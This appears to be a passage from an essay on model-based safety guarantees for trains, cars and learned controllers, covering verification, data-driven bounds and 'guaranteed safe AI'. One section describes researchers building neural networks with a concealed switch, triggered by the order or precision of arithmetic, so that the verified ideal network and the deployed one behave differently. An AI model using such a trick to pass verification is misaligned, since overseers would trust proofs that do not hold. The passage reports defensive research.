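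The signalling system's safety model assumed a predictable braking rate regardless of grip. A 2010 project document explains that allowing for every level of grip would have made the system too conservative in normal operation, and it left drivers to adapt when grip was very low. The braking standards referred to "normal" grip without quantifying it. Because engineers expected the system to prevent overruns, they accepted shorter safety margins beyond stopping points and did not assess overrun risk in detail. RAIB calls the misalignment between the safety models for the signalling and the trains a possible underlying factor.

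One of the others was a failed actuator. The train had an automatic sander, which drops sand in front of the wheels to improve grip, and RAIB concluded from tests that working sanders would have prevented the accident. The automatic sander didn't operate, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver didn't use a separate emergency sander. Staff had recorded a successful check of the automatic sander the day before, but the test button drew power from a different circuit and bypassed one of the relays, so it could not have revealed the faults.

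A model monitor would have detected no problem before the train reached the low-grip section, since the train had slowed normally at its earlier station stops. The train's motion on clean rails didn't reveal the sander's state.

### Sensors and perception

A safety formula assumes the measured state is correct. If a train's speedometer reads 19 metres per second when the true speed is 20, the formula requires only 119.5 metres of track before allowing acceleration. The train needs 130.75 metres, so it can overshoot by 11.25 metres even with perfect brakes. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can include it in the model, and the proof will then require a larger margin.

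Failing to recognise an object is harder to treat this way. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The rule for when the car may accelerate depends on the sign's position, which no sensor measures directly, so the car has to extract it from camera images. If it overlooks the sign, it has no position to use in the rule. Their system, FOSSIL, finds the relevant objects by comparing images with stored templates, then applies the safety rule to the positions it finds. They demonstrated it on a video game and acknowledge that it does not ensure that the template matching is robust. Proving that a vision system is correct would also require defining correct vision, which is difficult in general.

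Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is one such case. ABC13's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software in almost 4,000 vehicles could not recognise the zones or the ramp closures.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified networks against real sensor errors. They trained networks to steer a small racing car around right-angled corners in a hallway. The networks' only input was from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. The model therefore needed both equations for the car's motion and a formula for the distance each laser ray should measure given the positions of the walls. The formula was harder to verify than the equations, and checking the network took only about 10 percent of the total time.

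The safety property required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. The verification program, Verisig, finished the proof for seven of the twelve networks that read 21 rays each. For the other five, the program either ran out of time or crashed. The team then tested all twelve networks on a car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model.

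The real hallway had reflective surfaces. When a ray bounces off one, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction, so the wall appears to have a gap. The team ran each network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. The totals below group the networks by whether the proof had succeeded.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
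|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One network with a safety proof crashed into a wall in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway, and another did so in eight. The proofs covered every starting position in the strip, but they held only if the scanner measured the walls correctly.

The training algorithm predicted real performance better than the proof did. Each of the six networks trained with an algorithm called TD3 was safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified hallway, including one that Verisig had failed to verify. The six trained with an older algorithm, DDPG, ranged from no safe runs to eight. When the surfaces were covered, the unverified networks did just as well as the verified ones, so the results give little support to Ivanov and colleagues' description of verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour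 in that setting. Five unverified networks are also too few to show whether the two are correlated.

When the team deleted five rays near the corner in simulation, the simulated cars failed in much the same way as the real ones. This let the team identify afterwards what the model had left out, but none of the learning algorithms they tried produced a network that could handle the missing rays.

### Other road users

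A model of driving also has to describe what other drivers may do. Fulton and colleagues note that the model can leave those choices open but has to include every possible one. Predicting that another car will do one particular thing makes driving easier, because the controller needs to leave less room, but it also adds an assumption that the other driver can violate without doing anything unusual.

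In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had predicted that the car would continue forward, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to yield (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could arise at speeds over 40 miles per hour. The robotaxi was empty and nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to correct the software. A model that allowed for the car either continuing or stopping would have ruled out any manoeuvre that was safe in only one of these cases.

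Sometimes another vehicle moves in a way the designers had not considered. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup was partly in the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. The software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed at such an angle. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. The second collision shows how a fleet differs from individual drivers, since any of the 444 recalled vehicles could make the same mistake if it encountered the same rare arrangement of vehicles.

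Both recalls concern errors in the predictions inside driving software. Neither shows a failure of a formal proof, but a proof based on the same predictions would contain the same errors.

### Software and arithmetic

The network that a verifier analyses may differ from the network that runs on the vehicle, even though engineers usually think of the plant as the uncertain part and the software as within their control.

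The difference comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, a standard format, with rounding downwards:

$$2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1 = 1$$

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding 1 to a very large number can leave it unchanged, and the result of a longer sum can depend on the order of addition. Neural networks add up many products, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order each time. Verifiers, however, bound the output of an ideal network that computes without rounding. Doing the verification in exact arithmetic does not remove this mismatch, because the deployed network will still round.

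Szász and colleagues built networks with a concealed switch that responds to the order or precision of the additions, to show how much a deployed network can differ from the ideal one. The ideal network behaves well, but the deployed one can misclassify its inputs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found a milder version of the problem in an ordinary pretrained network by searching for inputs at which rounding made a verifier's claim false.

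These were laboratory attacks on networks that classify inputs, not accidents involving controllers. For most vehicles, poor brakes or a missed obstacle are probably more pressing risks. But many learned controllers work similarly to classifiers, choosing the action with the largest output. If "brake" and "accelerate" have nearly equal outputs, a small rounding difference could change which one the controller chooses. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy, because designers can bound its rounding errors and include that bound in the verification.

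### The highway study

In their 2025 highway study, Prebet and colleagues encountered mismatches in the actuators, the other traffic and the arithmetic. They started from a case study prepared for a conference, which supplied a written specification, the highway-env simulator and some trained networks. The task was to drive in a single lane without hitting the car ahead or being hit by the car behind.

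Their control envelope allows for much uncertainty. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment to any value within its physical limits. The controlled car must react at least once every $T$ seconds, but need not do so at regular intervals. Its braking power may vary, but not below a minimum $B_{\min}$. If the cars start far enough apart, the proof guarantees that they never collide, however long the trip.

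In the simulator, however, "brake" did not mean what it meant in the specification, where braking slows a moving car. For the supplied networks, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, and a simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating towards a new target of 15. The guarantee did not apply to this arrangement, so Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained their own network.

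That first network drove without a crash in the simulator's normal traffic. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

In a separate test, the team ran the network 1,000 times behind a car that braked hard, with the network's car limited to the minimum braking in the specification. Every run began in a state from which a safe controller could avoid a collision. The network crashed in 996 of the runs.

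Prebet and colleagues traced this mainly to the training traffic, which was much more predictable than the traffic in the proof. The simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, equations designed for studying congestion, and in this simulator they rarely brake hard. The network also always trained with full braking power, although the specification allows less, and it probably saw only a small part of the permitted starting states.

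The same network had no crashes in the hard-braking test when either a monitor or a shield enforced the envelope, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. This is strong evidence that the envelope is useful, but the guarantee did not strictly cover the test. The shield is supposed to compare the car's motion with the model, but the simulator differed from the model so much that a full comparison would have deactivated the shield in most states. The team therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to relax the shield's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

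They then tried to train a better network. Most runs now started in states that satisfied the invariant, and in each control round a car in the surrounding traffic had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units to make it easier to verify. It completed 1,000 test runs behind hard-braking cars without a crash.

The verifier still returned 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the 1,000 crash-free test runs suggest a crash rate below about 0.3 percent for starting conditions like those in the test. But the verifier searched every permitted state, including many the test would almost never have sampled.

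Some of the crashes appeared to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the controlled car crashed even when the team replaced the network's choice with an emergency stop, which the proof shows is safe from those states. The discrepancy arose because the simulator computes motion in small time steps, using Euler's method, whereas the model describes continuous motion.

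A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose a simulator takes ten steps per second and moves the car in each step at the speed it had at the start of that step. Because the car is slowing down, this slightly overestimates each movement, and the simulated car stops after 41 metres. With a hundred steps per second, it stops after 40.1 metres. If there is an obstacle 40.5 metres away, only the coarse simulation shows a collision. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the spurious crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the crash caused by the network's own choice remained.

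The simulator was fairly clearly wrong about the time steps, since real cars move continuously. It is less clear that it was wrong about the meaning of "brake", because a car could reasonably have a learned controller that sets a target speed and a simpler one that follows it. Prebet and colleagues took the written specification as correct throughout and attributed the errors to the simulator. They admit that this is not always justified, and ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions. Here the specification supported their choice, but other projects may have no such document. The specification describes an idealised straight road, and the study did not test whether the specification or the simulator matched a real car.

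## Can there be a safety guarantee without a model?

Because models go wrong in so many ways, some methods do without one and work directly from recordings of the plant. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, put the number of articles on such methods at a few hundred. Many of these articles promise guarantees for plants whose dynamics are "unknown", but that word needs care, because a short argument shows that recordings alone can't prove a plant safe in a state it has not yet visited.

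### Two plants that agree so far

Suppose engineers have recorded thousands of stops by a train, all on dry rails. The recordings could have come from either of two railways that are identical except that on one, wet leaves cover a stretch of track the train has not yet reached. A method that uses only the recordings must produce the same result for both railways, so it can't certify the train as safe on the dry one without also wrongly certifying it on the one with leaves.

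Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, put this in a form that also shows what would help. Their plant is an unknown function that takes each state to the next one. Before measuring anything, engineers have a set $U_0$ of functions that the plant might be. Each observed trajectory rules out the functions that disagree with it, which leaves a smaller set $U_k$ after $k$ trajectories. A starting state counts as safe for $T$ steps only if every remaining function keeps the plant in the safety region for that long:

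$$S_k^T = \bigcap_{f \in U_k} S^T(f)$$

Here $S^T(f)$ is the set of states that would be safe for $T$ steps if the plant were $f$. If $U_0$ contains every possible function, then for any untried state, $U_k$ still contains a function that immediately takes the plant out of the safety region. The only states that qualify are those from which the plant has already been observed to continue safely. At the start no state qualifies, so safe learning can't begin.

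A modest assumption changes this. Suppose the state is a single number that must stay between −10 and 10, and engineers assume that the next state is always $a$ times the current one, where $a$ is a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5. Any starting state up to 6.67 is then safe for one step, because even the largest possible $a$ takes it no further than 10. If they start the plant at 1 and observe 1.2, then $a$ must be 1.2, and starting states up to 8.33 are now known to be safe for one step. The engineers never tested a state near 8.33, and they can draw this conclusion only because they assumed that the plant multiplies every state by the same number.

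For linear plants with $n$ state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either recovers the plant exactly from at most $n$ safe measurements or proves that safe learning is impossible. The algorithm requires an initial set of candidate plants defined by linear inequalities.

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove an impossibility result for controllers. Their plant moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. The controller knows $g$, the effect of its own actions, but not $f$, the plant's drift. A function $\phi$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Put the plant at a boundary state $x_0$ where the gradient of $\phi$ isn't zero, and let the controller, which has seen only this state, choose any action $u_0$. The proof then picks a drift to defeat that action:

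$$f(x_0) = -\nabla\phi(x_0) - g(x_0)u_0$$

With this drift, $\phi$ changes at the rate $-\|\nabla\phi(x_0)\|^2$, which is negative, so the plant leaves the safe set at once. If the controller drives the toy car away from the wall at 3 metres per second, the counterexample is a conveyor belt that carries the car towards the wall at 4 metres per second. This belt can be chosen after the controller has acted because nothing the controller has observed rules it out.

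Once the controller has even an instant of history, Ray and colleagues can guarantee safety under certain conditions. If the car has just moved towards the wall at 1 metre per second while its wheels drove away at 3, the belt must be running towards the wall at 4, and the controller can speed up the wheels to compensate without a formula for the belt. But the belt must not change speed abruptly, and the controller must know which way its wheels push the car and roughly how strongly. In one simulation, they assumed only that their estimate of this strength was right to within a factor of five.

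That is a very small amount of knowledge about a plant, and it would be wonderful if it were generally enough. Unfortunately the theorem also requires that the controller be able to push the state in every direction. A train's throttle and brakes act on its speed and not directly on its position, so the condition fails. (Ray and colleagues' own bicycle example, with two state variables and a single steering angle, doesn't meet the condition as stated either.)

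### Guarantees from recorded motion

Samari and colleagues distinguish indirect methods, which first fit a model to the data and then analyse that model, from direct methods, which go from the data to a certificate or controller without that step. Direct methods still need some way to relate the states in the data to all the others.

One option is a bound on how abruptly things can change. Let $h(x)$ be a number that is zero or negative wherever a safety condition holds, for example one of the conditions on a barrier certificate. Engineers start the plant at the points of a grid, observe one step from each, and compute $h$ there. Suppose every state lies within a distance $\varrho$ of some grid point, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If $\mu$ is the worst value of $h$ on the grid, the condition holds everywhere as long as

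$$\mu + L\varrho \le 0$$

If grid points are one metre apart along a line, every state is within half a metre of a grid point. If the worst measured value is −2 and $L$ is 3, the sum is −2 + 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 and the proof succeeds. With the same measurements but an $L$ of 5, the sum is −2 + 5 × 0.5 = +0.5 and the proof fails.

A great deal therefore depends on $L$, and data can only raise the estimate of it. Two nearby measurements that differ sharply show that $L$ is large, but no finite set of measurements can show that it is small, because a steep change may lie between two grid points. Somebody therefore has to supply $L$ from knowledge of the plant.

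The grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables require 10,000 starting states and six require a trillion, some of them presumably dangerous. Samari and colleagues conclude that such methods mainly suit simulators, which are easy to restart. A guarantee obtained this way applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

Another option is to assume that the equations have a certain form, which can reduce the data requirement to a single recording. Suppose a plant obeys $x^+ = ax + bu$, where $x^+$ is the next state, and nobody knows $a$ or $b$. Starting from $x = 1$, engineers apply $u = 0$ and observe 1.2, then apply $u = 1$ and observe 1.94. They want a controller $u = Kx$ that halves the state at each step. The direct method looks for two weights, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that combine the two recorded steps into the desired one:

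$$1 \cdot g_1 + 1.2 \cdot g_2 = 1, \qquad 1.2\, g_1 + 1.94\, g_2 = 0.5$$

The first equation requires the recorded states, weighted by $g_1$ and $g_2$, to add up to a state of 1. The second requires the recorded next states, with the same weights, to add up to 0.5. The solution is $g_1 = 2.68$ and $g_2 = -1.4$, and applying these weights to the recorded actions gives $K = 0 \cdot 2.68 + 1 \cdot (-1.4) = -1.4$. The controller works, although the calculation does not use $a$ or $b$.

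But $a$ and $b$ are easy to recover, since the first recorded step gives $a = 1.2$ and the second then gives $b = 0.5$. For linear plants, Samari and colleagues' condition that the recording be sufficiently varied is exactly what is needed to solve for the whole model, so "without a model" here means only that the model has not been written down.

Some direct methods work even when the data don't fully identify the plant. If the action throughout the recording was $u = -x$, the data determine only the difference $a - b$. That is enough to predict what the controller $u = -x$ will do, even though $a$ and $b$ are unknown. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result by Werner and Peherstorfer that one can stabilise noise-free linear plants with less data than it takes to identify them. So a guarantee may need only part of a model, though it still depends on the assumption that the plant is linear.

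*TRUST* (Gardner, Nejati and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool based on this idea. The user uploads one recording of the plant, and the tool looks for a safety controller together with a barrier certificate that holds for unlimited time. It rejects recordings that aren't varied enough. It covers linear plants and plants whose equations are polynomials in the state, and the user has to know that the plant is one of these.

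Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go beyond polynomials in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, verifying neural barrier certificates with a formula built from one recording in place of the plant equations. The method requires a dictionary, a list of mathematical terms that must include every term in the true equations, so "unknown" in the title refers only to the coefficients. The recording must also be free of noise, although Wooding and colleagues expect that existing results would let them relax this requirement. For noisy data in general, Samari and colleagues explain that a guarantee without probabilities requires a known limit on the noise.

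A falling ball shows what can go wrong with a dictionary. Suppose a ball is dropped from 20 metres, with gravity taken as 10 m/s², and its height and speed are measured every half second. If the dictionary contains height, speed and a constant, the first four measurements determine all the coefficients. The resulting model fits those measurements perfectly, but it predicts that the ball will be 11.25 metres underground after 2.5 seconds. The recording ended before the bounce, so the four measurements would have been the same without a floor.

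A weaker structural assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the plant preserves order. If a train that starts faster never stops in a shorter distance, then one recorded stop from 25 metres per second within 200 metres shows that the train will also stop within 200 metres from any lower speed in the same conditions. Monotonicity requires neither equations nor a Lipschitz constant, and for many plants an engineer can justify it from basic physics. But it is still an assumption about stops that nobody has recorded.

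### Guarantees from random samples

Statistical methods require much less knowledge of the plant. Suppose engineers run a finished controller 1,000 times, under conditions drawn independently from some distribution, and observe no failures. If the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

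If a controller completes 1,000 runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent means that a controller with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, which also allows for failures. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.47 percent.

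The calculation uses no equations of motion, smoothness bound or dictionary, so it applies to any plant and any controller. But the guarantee it gives is weak by transport standards. A failure rate of 0.3 percent means 3,000 failures in a million trips, and engineers would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. The bound also covers only runs like those in the test, which is why the highway network that drove 1,000 test runs without a crash could still have thousands of unsafe regions.

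A clean record is easy to overinterpret. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. But if each mile counts as an independent trial, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million miles, and a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of a clean record. Dalrymple and colleagues do stress that such inferences may hold only under unreasonable assumptions, since human drivers might, for instance, become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

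It is also easy to wrongly assume that test runs are independent. A thousand runs on one dry afternoon share the same weather, so they are closer to one run than to a thousand as evidence about a year of service.

The test bound requires runs that played no part in training. Where data are scarce, engineers would rather use all of it for both purposes, and the scenario approach lets them. They draw $N$ random samples, find the design that best satisfies the safety conditions at those samples, and ask how often it will violate them elsewhere. For convex problems, a class in which any local optimum is also the global one, Samari and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples:

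$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon_1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2} + v + 1\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerated probability of a violation, $\varepsilon_2$ is the probability that the samples were misleading, and $v$ is the number of adjustable quantities in the design. With ten adjustable quantities, a 1 percent tolerance and a one-in-a-million chance of misleading samples, engineers need 4,964 samples. Reducing that chance to one in ten billion takes only 6,806. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 percent at the original one-in-a-million chance takes nearly 50,000, and no finite number of samples reduces the tolerance to zero. Samari and colleagues acknowledge that rare but critical violations remain possible.

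The meaning of the result also depends on what is sampled. If the samples are individual states, the safety condition fails in at most, say, 1 percent of states under the sampling distribution. More than 1 percent of trips could still be dangerous, because if the bad states all lie on the approach to one station, every train that stops there passes through them.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, avoid this problem by sampling whole trajectories. They train a network $V$ that satisfies the usual barrier conditions on initial and unsafe states. Along each recorded trajectory, $V$ must also rise slowly enough that it can't reach its lowest unsafe value within $T$ steps. For example, if $V$ is at most −1 in the initial states and at least 4 in the unsafe ones, it must rise by less than 0.05 per step over 100 steps. They then bound the probability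 that a new trajectory breaks these conditions, and therefore the probability that it is unsafe. The guarantee covers only $T$ steps and requires the initial states to be independent draws from one distribution, but they assume almost nothing about the dynamics.

Pick-to-Learn, Paccagnan and colleagues' method, extends such bounds to any training algorithm. It begins with an untrained controller and an empty training set. It finds the example on which the controller does worst, adds it to the training set, retrains, and repeats until the controller satisfies the safety property on every remaining example. The bound is tighter when the method adds fewer examples. If it stops after using 20 examples out of 1,000, their formula bounds the failure rate at about 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Holding out half the data for a test could give a bound of 0.6 percent, but only if the test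 found no failures, and it would leave at most 500 examples for training.

Pick-to-Learn requires independent examples but no knowledge of their distribution. However, it also requires working out how each new version of the controller would have performed on each example. If the examples are recorded gusts of wind, this means calculating where a drone with a different controller would have gone in those gusts, which takes a simulator or a set of equations. In many applications, a plant model is therefore needed to produce the data, even though the statistical guarantee doesn't depend on one.

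### When a new controller changes the data

Conformal prediction is another statistical method that avoids modelling the plant. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a car and a pedestrian. A program predicts the pedestrian's path, possibly badly. For each recording of a real pedestrian, engineers measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. With 99 recordings, they take the 95th smallest of these distances. If it is 1.4 metres, the car stays at least 1.4 metres plus its normal safety distance from the predicted path.

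The next pedestrian then stays within that radius with a probability of at least 95 percent. If the new pedestrian is no different from the 99 others, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old distances. The recordings and the new case must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable, as is always true of independent draws from one distribution.

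Now suppose the 1.4-metre radius is smaller than the engineers had feared, so they let the car drive faster. But the 99 pedestrians were walking in front of a slow car, and people behave differently in front of a fast one. The old recordings and the new pedestrian are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the engineers make new recordings with the faster car, they get a new radius, which leads to a new driving plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again.

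Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this circularity by bounding how strongly the pedestrian can react. If a change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration can shift the pedestrian's path by at most half a metre, and the new plan differs from the old one by at most 0.4 m/s², they add 0.2 metres to the radius. They also need a radius known to be safe for the first plan. Both requirements concern the plant, which here includes the pedestrian. The reaction bound is another Lipschitz constant, and I expect it to be hard to defend for people, who sometimes freeze or suddenly run.

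*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids such a bound in some settings. It uses the probability that a controller takes each action, which can be computed exactly even when the action's effects are unknown. Suppose a safe controller accelerates in 10 percent of cases and brakes in the rest, while a new one would accelerate in 40 percent. Each acceleration recorded under the safe controller then counts four times as much in estimating the new controller's risk. If accelerating led to a violation in 1 percent of cases and braking never did, the estimated risk rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The method caps these ratios so that the expected rate of violations stays below a level the user has set, and it rejects proposed actions as needed to stay within the cap.

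Actions that the safe controller never takes remain forbidden, since the method has no evidence about them. Prinster and colleagues also note that their reasoning assumes a stationary environment, one that keeps responding to the same action in the same way. A pedestrian who learns over several months that cars are being driven more aggressively would violate this assumption. They tested the method on tasks including medical question answering and the design of biological molecules.

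### Does every assumption count as a model?

All these methods make assumptions. If any assumption counts as a model, the claim that every safety guarantee depends on a model is trivial, because every proof needs assumptions.

The claim has more content if "model" means a dynamical model, as it usually does in control. One can then ask whether an assumption restricts where the plant may go from a state that nobody has tried. A smoothness bound on the plant does. Given recorded states $x_i$ and the states $y_i$ that followed them, the bound confines the state after $x$ to the set

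$$F(x) = \{\, y : \|y - y_i\| \le L\,\|x - x_i\| \ \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

This is a dynamical model. It predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one, but a verifier can use it just as it would use equations. Combining a recording with a polynomial form or a dictionary also gives a dynamical model, usually a much more precise one.

The assumption of independent sampling, by contrast, does not describe where the plant goes from any particular state, and engineers can often ensure that it holds. If a random number generator picks the starting states, they are independent draws. An operator that picks 1,000 of last year's 100,000 trips at random and checks each one gets a valid bound on last year's failure rate, however complicated the railway is.

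This is a counterexample to the claim that every guarantee needs a dynamical model, but the bound covers only last year's trips. Applying it to next year assumes that the brakes, the weather and the other traffic will produce similar trips, which no sampling procedure can ensure. The method also requires running the real plant many times before anyone knows that it is safe. Running a simulator instead avoids the danger but requires a model.

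The claim is therefore defensible only for proofs that a plant will never reach a bad state, including from states that nobody has tried. Such proofs need an assumption that restricts the plant's dynamics. Without such an assumption, engineers can still bound how often the plant fails in trips like those they sampled. Most of the safety properties that people want from trains and cars require that a bad state is never reached, while most of the evidence that doesn't use a model only bounds a failure rate.

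### Properties of the software alone

Some guarantees need no model of the system being controlled. A verifier can prove from a network's weights that its steering command never exceeds ten degrees, whatever the input. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas people usually care about outcomes. For example, a proof that a network never commands a speed above 5 metres per second doesn't show that the car will stay within that limit on a steep hill.

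Checking a network against a control envelope also proves a property of the network's inputs and outputs, and that property matters for safety only because the envelope is based on a model of the plant.

Even a bound on outputs assumes that the computer behaves as the verifier models it, and rounding alone can make that false. Computer scientists argued over this gap long before neural networks were common. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, which describes the world through a model. The proof does not establish that the model fits the world. His best-known example is an American early-warning system that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not considered the moon, and a proof that the software met its specification would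 not have revealed the omission.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but can have only fallible evidence about a program running on a physical computer, because it is a causal process. The article drew angry letters from computer scientists, some of whom felt he was attacking a claim they had never made.

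Fetzer is right that no theorem guarantees the behaviour of a physical object, but proofs are still useful, just as engineering calculations are. A proof about the train assumes that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² and that the controller acts every second. Engineers can measure both. Without the proof, they would also be unsure whether the braking formula is right for every combination of speed and distance.

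### World models for AI systems

The same disagreement has also arisen on a larger scale in debates over advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend guarantees of this type well beyond vehicles. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violating the specification. Their 2024 position paper presents it as a research programme with major unsolved problems.

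"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, and higher levels include models that human experts have audited and models that are provably faithful to the laws of physics. At level 5 there is again no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The argument from indistinguishable plants suggests that few properties can meet this requirement. For any action, there is a possible world in which it causes a disaster, so the properties that can be guaranteed are mostly about the system's own outputs.

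Critics doubt that we can obtain adequate world models outside controlled settings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs operate on symbols, and that strong conclusions about the physical world would require far better models and measurements of things like human biology than we have.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to this type of objection by saying that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is correct, but with an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee after 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. To keep it at 99.9 percent, the error probability has to be about one in a million, and somebody has to justify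 that number for situations that may never have occurred.

They also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This does not seem to follow, because carrying out a plan requires a model that is accurate along one course of events, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course that the system's actions might cause. A system can also do harm by accident, even if it understands its surroundings poorly.

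Dalrymple and colleagues' most persuasive reply is that the objection applies to every safety strategy. Testing, monitoring and human judgement also depend on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down true ones for an open environment. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if no sufficiently accurate model is possible, presumably nobody can ensure that the system meets its specification.

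They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest leaving people's choices open, as the highway envelope did for the other car, but the system may then be allowed to do very little. If a pedestrian may step off the kerb at any moment, a car that must be safe in every case can hardly drive past a busy pavement faster than walking pace.

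## How can a guarantee be made to hold across many possible models?

Engineers rarely know a train's exact braking rate, but they may be confident that it lies between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². A proof that covers every rate in that range holds without anyone knowing the exact one, but the controller must always leave enough room to stop with the weakest brakes in the range. If engineers measure the train's braking as it runs, they can let the controller leave less room, and they may also discover that the range was wrong.

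### Safety against every disturbance within a bound

The standard way to cover a range of plants is to add a disturbance to the equations, a term that stands for everything they leave out. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, did this for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that had to learn vertical flight without hitting the floor or the ceiling. Their model is

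$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x)$$

where $x_1$ is the height, $x_2$ the vertical speed, $u$ the thrust command and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. They estimated the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The disturbance $d(x)$ is unknown and may differ from state to state, but it must stay within a bound $\hat{D}(x)$.

The safety analysis treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game. The controller chooses thrust to keep the vehicle as far as possible from the floor and ceiling, and the opponent chooses any disturbance within the bound to bring it as close as possible. $V(x)$ is the smallest distance that occurs if both play perfectly from state $x$, and it is negative if the vehicle hits the floor or ceiling. States where $V$ is zero or more are safe against every disturbance within the bound.

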